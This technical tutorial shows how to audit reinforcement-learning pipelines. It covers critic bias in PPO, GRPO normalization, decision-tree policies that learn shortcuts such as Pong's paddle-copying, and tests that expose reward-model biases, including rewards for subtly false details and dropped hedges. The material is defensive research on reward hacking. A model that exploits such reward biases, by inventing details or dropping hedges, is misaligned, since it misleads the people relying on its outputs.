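In the last row, removing the bias entirely made the updates noisier, which lowered the score by 12 points. The paper also reports a run "without decoupled GAE" that scored 29.4. It matches the λ = 1 run on two other measures as well, so it may be the same run. If so, the paper never isolates the harm from training a pretrained critic on λ = 0.95 targets.

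*VAPO* reports a second set of ablations, on a similar model. The full recipe, which makes seven changes to PPO, scored 60 on the 2024 AIME problems. Removing only the critic's pretraining cut the score to 11, and removing only the decoupling cut it to 33. Plain PPO scored 5, again with far shorter responses.

### Whether any critic will do

Yuan and colleagues claim that plugging in an arbitrary value function "does not introduce additional bias to the policy gradient". They rewrite the GAE advantage as a mixture of multi-step returns minus $V(s_t)$, then correctly drop $V(s_t)$ because it is a baseline. But every multi-step return that stops before the end of the response contains the critic's estimate of a later state's value, and that state depends on the token chosen at step $t$. Those estimates stay in the formula, so their errors can bias the gradient.

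The roof example refutes the claim as worded, because at λ = 0.95 an arbitrary critic produces an advantage gap between two equally good phrases. Schulman and colleagues had correctly stated in 2015 that λ below 1 introduces bias whenever the critic is inaccurate. The narrower claim that using a different λ to train the critic adds no new source of bias does hold, and a critic trained on actual rewards probably has smaller errors to pass on.

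*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) makes the related argument that value estimates resist reward hacking because they act as a baseline and don't change the objective in expectation. This is true at λ = 1, the setting the paper reports for its critic's pretraining, but the argument wouldn't apply to a pipeline that used λ = 0.95.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias either. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. In simulated control tasks, they also estimated the true policy gradient from about two million attempts and measured how closely each method's updates pointed in that direction. Their approximation for the expected cosine similarity with a batch of $B$ attempts is

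$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise and $c$ is the cosine similarity of the method's average update. Larger batches shrink the ν/B term, but they can't lift the result above $c$. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's ν was about 4,000 on the longest task. A batch of 1,024 therefore reaches 45% of its ceiling, and a batch of 65,536 reaches 97%. Every PPO variant had a lower $c$ than GRPO there, and the variant that relied most on the critic lost more alignment as training went on.

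The language-model runs fit this account. On mathematics problems, PPO beat GRPO with batches of 4 and 16. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO beat the PPO variant that relied most on the critic and tied with the two that relied on it less. So a habit caused by the critic's bias should persist when the developer enlarges the batch, and if the habit weakens instead, noise is a plausible cause.

Lack of bias doesn't guarantee a stable run. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) used PPO with λ = 1 to train a model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, and the model's reward still collapsed. The zero-bias proof applies to the exact policy gradient, but PPO alters that gradient by clipping large changes in token probabilities. When the researchers replaced the clipping rule, training became stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99.

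### Critics that the policy maximizes

In PPO, the policy tries out tokens and the critic helps interpret the resulting rewards. DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three algorithms common in robotics, use the critic more directly. Their critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of an action in a state, and the policy learns to choose actions that maximize $Q$ (SAC also rewards variety). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes TD3's policy loss as the negative of the critic's average output, so there is no λ to set to 1, as there is in PPO.

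Training a policy this way favors actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with both equally likely. The estimates are right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 three times out of four, so its average is 0.55. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is almost always 0.6. The critic's estimates for earlier states are then updated using the inflated values of later ones.

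In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) measured overestimation by the critic in DDPG on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. Over a million training steps, they compared the critic's average estimate across 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They plotted both curves but did not tabulate the gap, which they described as "a very clear overestimation bias".

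TD3 counters overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate when updating both. This can cause underestimation, which TD3's developers preferred because a policy avoids actions that are undervalued. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation as a problem too. An auditor of a TD3 policy should therefore look for good actions it never takes as well as bad ones it favours.

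This concern rarely arises in language-model pipelines. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing actor-critic methods for language models all use the critic in the PPO style, and nobody has yet explored learning directly through the critic as SAC does.

### Training without a critic

GRPO, which compares a group of responses to the same prompt, gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage:

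$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. No critic means no critic error. The reward model, judge or checker still supplies $r_i$, however, so all its quirks remain. Two details of the arithmetic also need checking.

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ can make a trivial reward strongly affect training. For example, a pipeline might give 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.01 for tidy formatting. Once the policy solves a problem every time, only the formatting reward still varies. If one response in a group of 16 gets the extra 0.01, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, the same as if the extra reward were 1. On such prompts, the division has much the same effect as a far smaller β. Wei and colleagues warn that it can overweight uninformative groups, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it.

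The other detail is how the pipeline averages over tokens. *VAPO* notes that averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives the tokens of long responses less weight. With equal advantages, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. Weighting all tokens equally gives long wrong answers more influence on the update, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), another method without a critic, normalizes each response's contribution to limit this "length-amplified negative feedback". Response length can therefore drift because of the averaging rule, even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

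An auditor also shouldn't assume that a new model was trained without a critic. GRPO needs several responses per prompt, which takes a lot of compute when each response is a long session of tool use. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was trained partly with Hou and colleagues' method, which uses a critic and one response per prompt.

### Checks on a critic

A critic's correct output depends on the policy it accompanies, so the auditor needs matching checkpoints of both, or training logs that record the critic's estimates and the rewards. The logs alone support most of these checks. The auditor should also ask what information the critic received. Qi and colleagues gave their critic, but not the policy, the reference answer. This made the critic more accurate, but in a small-data test, performance on new problems began to decline earlier.

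The usual summary statistic is explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance (EV) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that at λ = 1, under their assumptions about the critic's errors, a negative EV means the critic adds more noise than a constant baseline would. On the puzzle game Sokoban, EV stayed low for roughly the first 150 training steps, while the success rate was low and unstable. Yuan and colleagues advise pretraining a critic until its EV is "sufficiently low", and *VAPO* repeats the advice. This is presumably a slip, because a good critic has a high EV.

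EV can also be high because developers measured it against the wrong target. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, EV quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. They had measured it against a λ = 0.99 target, which contains the critic's own earlier estimates. The auditor should recompute EV against observed rewards. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that EV depends on how much the rewards vary, so comparisons between runs also need care.

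Even when measured correctly, explained variance (EV) is too coarse to reveal a particular bias. Suppose the critic is off by 0.3 on every state that follows a certain phrase, and those states make up 1% of the total. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common and this error is unrelated to the critic's other errors, it lowers EV by only about 0.004.

#### Predicted against realized return

To find such an error, the auditor can sort unfinished responses by a suspected trait, such as a hedge about the roof, and compare the critic's average estimate with the average reward that followed. If the critic is 0.1 too high for one group and accurate for the other, the auditor needs about 390 responses per group to detect the error when rewards are 0 or 1, according to the sample-size formula for comparing phrase counts. The auditor must sort using only the text so far, because the critic had no access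 to the rest, and should include responses that the pipeline discarded for being too long. *EasyPPO* (2026) shows that filtering such responses out of both the policy's and the critic's training changes the policy's objective.

Some of a critic's errors show up only within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a 4-billion-parameter model at various points in its responses, sampled several continuations from each point, and used their success rate as that point's value. The value often jumped or fell sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate barely moved. The critic's estimates still separated good responses from bad ones overall, so a check on whole responses might have missed the problem. Li and colleagues partly blame the training target, which repeats the same final reward at every token and so penalizes any variation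 in the estimates within a response.

When the critic is flat and λ is low, early tokens get little signal, because the critic's estimates hardly change and the final reward has almost no weight. Shan and colleagues tested a related ability by asking critics to pick the best of several possible next passages. A standard critic succeeded 60% of the time with two candidates, 39% with four and 20% with eight, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for random choice. Their alternative, a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, succeeded 71%, 49% and 33% of the time.

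#### Advantage by token position

Yuan and colleagues' plot of advantages against token position is easy to reproduce. With an accurate critic, the average advantage should be zero at every position, since the advantage compares a token with the policy's own average from that state. The auditor should count positions from the start of the response. Distance from the end depends on tokens the policy hadn't yet written, so averages grouped by that distance needn't be zero even with a perfect critic.

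The plot should use raw advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation, and Qi and colleagues point out that the subtraction can make a small positive advantage negative. They also found that an unconstrained critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, which an auditor can spot without a plot. A slope in the plot indicates a faulty critic at any λ, but the fault can bias the policy only when λ is below 1.

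#### Setting λ to 1

If the logs contain every estimate and reward, the auditor can recompute the advantages at λ = 1 without retraining. In the roof example, changing λ from 1 to 0.95 raises the average advantage of "The roof is sound" by 0.01 and lowers that of the hedged phrase by 0.005, which creates the spurious gap of 0.015. A gap that small takes many examples to detect, but an error that lasts for 100 tokens would produce a gap about twenty times as large.

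A full rerun at λ = 1 tests whether the bias produced the habit. The 12-point difference in Yuan and colleagues' AIME scores suggests that the two runs may learn at different speeds, although in Wei and colleagues' control tasks, λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of their lightest reliance on the critic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor should therefore compare checkpoints with similar average rewards and use several random seeds. If the insurer's summaries stop leaving out the surveyor's doubts in the rerun, the critic is the likely cause. If the omissions persist, the auditor should examine the reward model.

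## Reading a decision-tree policy trained by a neural critic

People can read the insurer's summarizer's output, but not its weights. For simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole or crossing a grid, developers can make the policy a decision tree small enough to read in full, even though the critic that helps train it is a neural network. Such a tree shows how much an auditor can learn from the policy alone.

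### A small tree and a large critic

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues) introduces SYMPOL, which uses PPO to train a decision tree that is axis-aligned (each node compares one feature with one threshold) and hard (each input follows exactly one branch). Gradient descent normally can't train such a tree, because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves every output the same. SYMPOL computes each split as a smooth function rounded to 0 or 1, then ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. The policy is therefore an ordinary decision tree throughout training. Each tree starts with 255 nodes, and pruning redundant branches leaves an average of 50.5 across five control tasks.

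Marton and colleagues use a full neural network for the critic because "we do not have the same requirements for the critic". They argue that the critic can handle the task's complexity while the policy stays simple and just as interpretable. When they gave the critic the same architecture as the policy, the average normalized score fell from 0.988 to 0.080. The critic also used the policy's hyperparameters in that test, which may explain some of the drop.

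Their argument holds for what the tree does, but not for why training produced it. One of their trees for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, has 59 nodes. The upper nodes mostly test the pole's angle and angular velocity, while many of the lower ones test the cart's position, which a perfect policy doesn't need. A reader can't tell whether those position tests came from the reward, an error in the critic or chance. The reward probably doesn't explain them, since the CartPole runs averaged the maximum score of 500 with trees averaging only 39 nodes.

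The critic could have influenced the trees, because its errors can bias the policy's updates whenever λ is below 1, and the hyperparameter search tried only λ values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. For Pendulum, another balancing task, the selected value was 0.8. At that value, a reward ten steps away has a direct weight of about 0.1, so the tree learned about later consequences mostly through the critic. None of the paper's four ablations tests whether critic errors changed the trees.

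### The agent that followed the wall

Marton and colleagues use a case study to show what reading the tree can reveal. In DistShift, a small grid world, an agent that sees only a three-by-three patch of squares must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL's tree scored 0.939 and a neural policy scored 0.951, so both appeared to have learned the task.

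The tree's strategy was much cruder. It kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and it avoided lava but could not get around it. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. In one of their two illustrated examples, it walked past the goal before stopping at the lava. They don't report a success rate over many levels. Neural policies failed in the same way, which suggests that the fixed training levels caused the shortcut, rather than the tree or one faulty critic.

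Retraining with random positions produced a tree that solved both examples. The paper prints it as code with seven tests, and reading that code reveals another possible flaw. If there is a wall two squares ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, and the square to the right is free, the tree moves forward without checking whether the square directly ahead contains lava. Whether this arrangement occurs depends on how the level generator places lava, but an auditor could build a test for it in minutes.

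The case study is weaker evidence than it looks, because DistShift was built to expose this kind of failure. The researchers had a rough idea of what to look for, which an auditor often won't have.

### When the tree is a copy

A more common approach is distillation, in which developers train a neural policy (the teacher) and then fit a tree to its decisions. In VIPER, a method from 2018, the tree plays the game, the teacher labels each state with the action it would take, and the developers refit the tree to the growing set of labeled states. VIPER gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters more according to the teacher's value estimates, so those estimates influence the tree through the weights as well as the labels.

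The person reading a distilled tree is reading a copy of the policy that the critic helped train. Marton and colleagues call the resulting gap "information loss" and measure it by comparing the trained policy's reward with that of the final tree. They made their copies with a simplified version of VIPER:

| Task | Neural teacher | Copied tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL in validation | SYMPOL in final test |
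|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 256 | −150 | −9 | −57 |
| Pendulum | −169 | −854 | −305 | −323 |

Cohen's d summarizes the gaps by dividing the difference between two averages by their standard deviation. A value above 0.8 counts as large. The average was 2.5 for copies of depth 8, 3.4 for copies of depth 5, and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's figure is close to zero partly because a better test score on one task offset worse scores on others. The neural policy averaged 0.3 without any conversion, so the measure also picks up ordinary differences between validation and test. The better argument for SYMPOL is that it has no conversion step that could reduce performance.

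Avoiding information loss doesn't guarantee a good policy. On LunarLander, SYMPOL's tree scored −57 in the final test, compared with 241 for the neural policy. Larger trees can do much better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled a LunarLander tree that scored 233, but they allowed up to 1,024 leaves, far more than most people could follow.

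Ringer and Tokic took their distillation method from INTERPRETER, which Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues presented in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). INTERPRETER's trees can compare two features, which makes rules about distance easier to express. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games but failed to control two simulated walking robots. Weighting the states as VIPER does made little difference. Ringer and Tokic used a larger limit of 1,024 leaves, but on Walker2d, one of those robots, their tree's reward was still only 1,815, compared with 3,917 for the teacher.

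A high score doesn't show that a tree is a faithful copy of its teacher either. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander teacher scored only 149, so the tree that scored 233 must have been making different decisions. The difference isn't a problem if the developer deploys the tree, because the auditor can read the deployed policy. But if the developer deploys the neural network and offers the tree as an explanation, the auditor should measure how often the two choose the same action in states that the network visits. If they agree 99% of the time and disagreements are independent, there is only a 13% chance that they agree throughout a 200-step episode.

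### Exact trees from a neural network

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) uses unreadable methods to get a readable policy. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. The paper's version hides the features from the policy network. At each step, the network can either act or take a small penalty to test a feature, for example whether the pole's angle is above a certain value. It receives only the bounds that these tests establish, and the bounds reset after it acts.

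The network's choices depend only on the bounds, so its behaviour is equivalent to a decision tree. A short procedure extracts the tree by querying the network after each possible test result. The critic receives the full features, but only during training. On a crafting task, this method and VIPER both produced trees that earned the best possible reward. The average tree depth was 3.9 with one version of this method and 6.0 with one version of VIPER. Topin and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER copying needless complexity from its teacher.

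The extraction is exact, but training may still produce a poor tree. Kohler, Akrour and Preux tested the approach in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) on seven toy classification tasks, each with 16 data points that a tree of depth two could classify perfectly. Neither PPO nor a related algorithm, TRPO, consistently found the best tree.

To find out why, Kohler, Akrour and Preux built a version that calculated the critic's values exactly and stored the policy in a table. It found the best tree every time. When they replaced only the exact critic with a neural network, some runs still succeeded but many didn't. Replacing only the policy table with a neural network also led to worse trees. PPO often produced a tree with no splits. They suggest that testing a feature seems wasteful until the policy has learned to use the answer, and that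 errors in the critic make it harder to overcome this early bias against testing.

These problems are tiny, and the result may not carry over to SYMPOL, which trains its tree differently. Still, the result is the most direct evidence here that a critic's errors can determine which tree a developer gets. A tree with no splits is as readable as a policy can be, but a developer couldn't tell from reading it that a better tree was available.

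### The Pong player that ignored the ball

The strongest case for reading the policy comes from the video game Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built SCoBots, agents whose inputs are object positions and relations such as the distance between two paddles. They trained a small neural policy on these inputs with PPO, then used VIPER to distill it into a decision tree. The Pong agent averaged about 17 points, compared with 14.6 for a human baseline.

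In a sample state, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, and in random play the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore do well by copying the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues checked this with two altered versions of the game. One hid the opponent while it kept playing, and the other froze the opponent after each return. With the opponent hidden, both their agents and standard neural agents that play from the screen image fell to the level of random play. The researchers had also made importance maps for the standard agents, showing which parts of the image most affect a decision. These maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they gave no hint of the problem.

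Removing the opponent from the inputs and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues later made a similar fix without retraining. One of the six tests in their INTERPRETER tree used the opponent's vertical position, and they replaced it with the ball's. The edited tree played the normal game as well as the original and no longer got worse when the opponent froze.

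Delfosse and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the shortcut as previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use its paddle as a cue. The tree made the reliance explicit, but only the altered games confirmed it in the neural agents. Readable policies can also learn such shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that both neural and symbolic agents systematically fail on simplified versions of the tasks they trained on.

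A faulty critic probably didn't cause the Pong shortcut. When the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, following either one earns nearly the same reward, so even a perfect critic would score them almost equally. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable signal.

### Auditing a tree

The auditor should begin by listing the features that the tree tests and asking whether a sound policy needs each one. The auditor should also look for relevant features that the tree doesn't test, such as the goal in DistShift. Rarely used branches need as much attention as frequently used ones, because Ringer and Tokic found that some seldom-visited nodes were crucial to the reward.

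The auditor next looks for features that are strongly correlated in the training data. At a correlation of 99.6%, one feature leaves only 0.8% of the variance in the other unexplained. Ordinary play rarely separates two such features, so the auditor has to build inputs that do. In Pong, freezing the opponent is a cleaner test than hiding it, because a missing opponent is unlike anything in training and could cause a failure for that reason alone.

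Comparing several trees can help explain where a suspicious test came from. SYMPOL takes about 30 seconds to run a million training steps on most of the control tasks, so an auditor could train 20 trees in ten minutes. Trees with different shapes can encode the same rule, so the auditor should compare their actions on the same set of states. If a habit appears with only some random seeds, the cause may be chance or an unstable critic. To tell which, the auditor can keep the policy's starting weights fixed and change only the critic's.

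A habit that appears with every seed more likely comes from the reward or the training environment, although critics with the same design can also share a bias. Retraining at λ = 1 tests for a shared bias. If the habit remains, the auditor should examine what the reward leaves out. For example, players of the Atari game Seaquest are supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for collecting them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that their tree rescued at least one diver in only 18.6% of games. After they added one line telling the agent to surface once it had a diver, the figure rose to 98.5%.

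## Testing a reward model before it is used

The insurer can test its reward model before training any summarizer on it. Most of the tests need only the reward model and some reports and summaries for it to score. Passing them doesn't guarantee that training will go well, because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the trained policy may write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. But the tests can catch a bias before a summarizer learns it, and the comparisons used to train the reward model are a good place to start looking.

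### What the comparisons leave open

Each comparison consists of a report $x$, the summary $y_w$ that a surveyor picked, and the summary $y_l$ that the surveyor passed over. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimizing

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

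If 100 surveyors compare the same two summaries and 57 pick the one with "on balance", the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.57, which makes the score gap d equal to ln(57/43), or about 0.28. If all 100 pick it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the scores depends partly on when the engineers stopped training. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still have very different scales. A bias of 0.3 means little until the auditor compares it with β, or with the usual gap between two summaries of the same report.

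If summaries of two different reports score 2.1 and 1.8, the auditor can't conclude that the one scoring 2.1 is better, because score differences are only meaningful between summaries of the same report.

The ambiguity is more serious when two features always occur together. Suppose the reward is $a$ points for accuracy plus $b$ points for the phrase "on balance", and in every training pair the more accurate summary is also the one with the phrase. The difference in reward between the two summaries is then always $a+b$, so a reward model with $a=1$ and $b=0$ fits the data exactly as well as one with $a=0$ and $b=1$, which ignores accuracy. More pairs like these won't distinguish the two models. The engineers need pairs in which only the less accurate summary has the phrase.

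In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a preference dataset in which the word "AI" appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and fitted a reward model to the best and worst answers to each prompt. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When people labeled answers under the same protocol, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

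The researchers then wrote 1,000 new pairs of answers with similar content, one with the word "AI" and one without. The reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of the pairs, and the average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without. In a similar test, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time, so the reward model had learned a preference that its labeler did not have. When the researchers trained the policy against the reward model with PPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

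A word is unlikely to correlate so closely with quality in an ordinary policy's drafts. But most pipelines collect comparisons of the policy's own drafts, so the policy's habits determine which features occur together in the data. The insurer could weaken such correlations by including summaries from other writers.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether the reward model has a bonus for "on balance", the auditor can insert the phrase into existing summaries and score each one before and after. Here are made-up scores for summaries of five reports:

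| Report | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| E | −1.7 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The changes in score vary much less from report to report than the scores themselves. Their standard deviation is about 0.25, so the average change across five pairs has a standard error of 0.11. This result falls just short of significance at the 5% level, and a few more pairs would probably settle whether the phrase raises the score. If the auditor instead compared unrelated summaries with and without the phrase, detecting the same bonus would take roughly 390 summaries of each kind, because the scores themselves have a standard deviation of about 1.5.

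The average also hides differences between reports. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^4$, about 55, for report A, but by $e^{-1}$, about 0.4, for report D. If reports like D share a feature, such as a bad roof, the auditor should test them separately.

An edit usually changes more than one thing. Inserting "on balance" also makes the summary two words longer, so the auditor should insert a neutral phrase of the same length into the same summaries and subtract its effect on the score. Testing for a trait such as overconfidence requires rewriting whole sentences, and the rewriter's style may also affect the score.

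Even a perfect edit measures only the feature's direct effect on the reward. Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-N with outside reward models that had no bias towards "AI", and the word still became more common as N grew, because the policy's better answers contained it. The word did not become more common when they made answers with and without it equally good. So the auditor should also score the starting model's unedited summaries and compare the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ for those with and without the feature. By Shapira and colleagues' condition, the feature will spread if the average is higher for the summaries that have it.

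### Searching for biases nobody has named

Paired edits can only test a feature that someone already suspects of affecting the score. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to suggest such features. They wrote 20 topics, such as questions about made-up events, and generated user prompts for each. Several open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read the answers with their scores and proposed features that might raise the score.

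To test each proposed feature $A$, a rewriting model produced versions of the same answer with and without it. The researchers computed two numbers:

- $R(A)$, the average amount by which the feature raised the reward.
- $J(A)$, how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the feature.

A feature counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above 0 and $J(A)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors it and the judge does not. The search kept the features that did best on these two measures, used a language model to generate variations on them, and tested again.

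They applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidates across seven topics. Ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts, with three different rewriting models.

The oddest finding was that the reward model favored triple spaces between words in answers to questions about political opinions. The search began with one answer that contained a typo, from which the language model proposed "spelling or typographical errors" as a feature to test. Those errors lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward by 0.91. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred it only 3% of the time. A one-pass search would probably have missed this because the first feature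 lowered the reward.

Invented details are a more worrying case. The search found that, on questions about made-up events, the reward model favored unsourced quotations attributed to an official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature of their own, specific and subtly false details, and found that it raised the reward by 2.52. The judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance of being picked, but this reward model's gaps can be much larger. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that it scored sound advice an average of 37 points above harmful advice.

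Which of these findings to fix first depends partly on what the starting model already does. A language model almost never writes triple spaces, so training has little to amplify there, but it may well already invent details.

To measure what the search could miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards section headers, lists and openers such as "Sure". The first step of the search could still propose the right feature when random noise swamped the planted bonus. This suggests that the language model was not relying only on the scores, so it might do worse with an unfamiliar bias. How often the feature appeared mattered more than the noise, and the step worked best when a fair share of answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. The estimates are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

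The method also depends on the reward model and the judge disagreeing, so it can't detect a bias they share. If the insurer's reward model and the judge both favor confident summaries, the search will discard confidence as a possible bias. A few surveyors with the full reports would be a better check for that feature. The results also varied by topic. The search found nothing for 13 of the 20 topics, and lists raised the reward for how-to guides but not for a broad mix of prompts. The auditor should therefore run the search on the insurer's own reports.

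### Removing a bias from inside the network

With access to the weights, the auditor can look for the bias in the network's activations. A typical reward model condenses the prompt and response into a list of several thousand numbers, $h$, then computes the score as a weighted sum of them, $r = w\cdot h$.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for directions in $h$ that correspond to biases. For hedging, they took answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the same answers stated directly. They averaged $h$ over each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, known as a linear probe. They then removed each response's component along $p$:

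$$h_{\text{new}} = h-(p\cdot h)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{new}} = r-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

The second equation holds for any reward model that ends in a weighted sum. It shows that the correction always subtracts the same multiple, $w\cdot p$, of the response's component along $p$, so the method suits a bias that works much the same way in every context. It can't penalize a feature in one context and leave it alone in another unless the component differs between them.

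They tested five reward models, four of them recent:

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them | Smaller |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge | Smaller in all five |
| Position in a list of options | Results varied by 2–28% with the position of the answer | Smaller in three |
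| Agreement with the user | Models favored the user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases | No improvement without other costs |
| Familiar writing style | Scores correlated weakly with how likely particular language models were to write the response | Classed as resistant to a linear fix |

The hedging result matters most to the insurer. All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. Training with a reward model that has this bias would help remove "could not confirm" from the summaries.

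Fein and colleagues tested agreement only on questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. Removing the agreement direction reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other problems. They conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information.

Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, the researchers' statistical test for lost accuracy was lenient. It ruled out only a drop of 5 points, which is about the whole spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Results also differ by model. In a separate test, removing directions for stated confidence at full strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35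 to 0.13 for another. The auditor should therefore rerun all the other bias tests after each correction, especially since Fein and colleagues warn that fixing one bias can redirect it into another.

### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The reward model can retain the base model's biases.

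In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama. They used 54 prompts. Half were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst. For each prompt, they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, so the results don't depend on which answers the researchers chose to sample. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success") with the ranks of words associated with communion (such as "love").

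Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers naming the greatest thing, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect was medium (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43). The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones. The underlying language models showed the same split in their next-token probabilities before any reward training.

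Published reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed early in training, then stabilized about a third of the way through. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that didn't close the gap between a Qwen-based model and the other two. For an insurer with 10,000 comparisons, the choice of base model will probably matter.

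The insurer's engineers can easily adapt this design from one-word answers, such as "freedom" or "love", to inspection summaries. They can train two reward models on the same comparisons from different base models, score the same summaries with both, and read those on which the rankings differ most. The labels can't explain these differences, because both models were trained on the same ones. The test won't reveal any leaning that the two base models share.

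### What the labels contribute

Random mistakes by surveyors can make a reward model less decisive without changing which summary it favors. If 95% of surveyors would pick the better of two summaries, the fitted gap between their reward scores is 2.9. If one label in ten is then flipped at random, the better summary wins 86% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.8.

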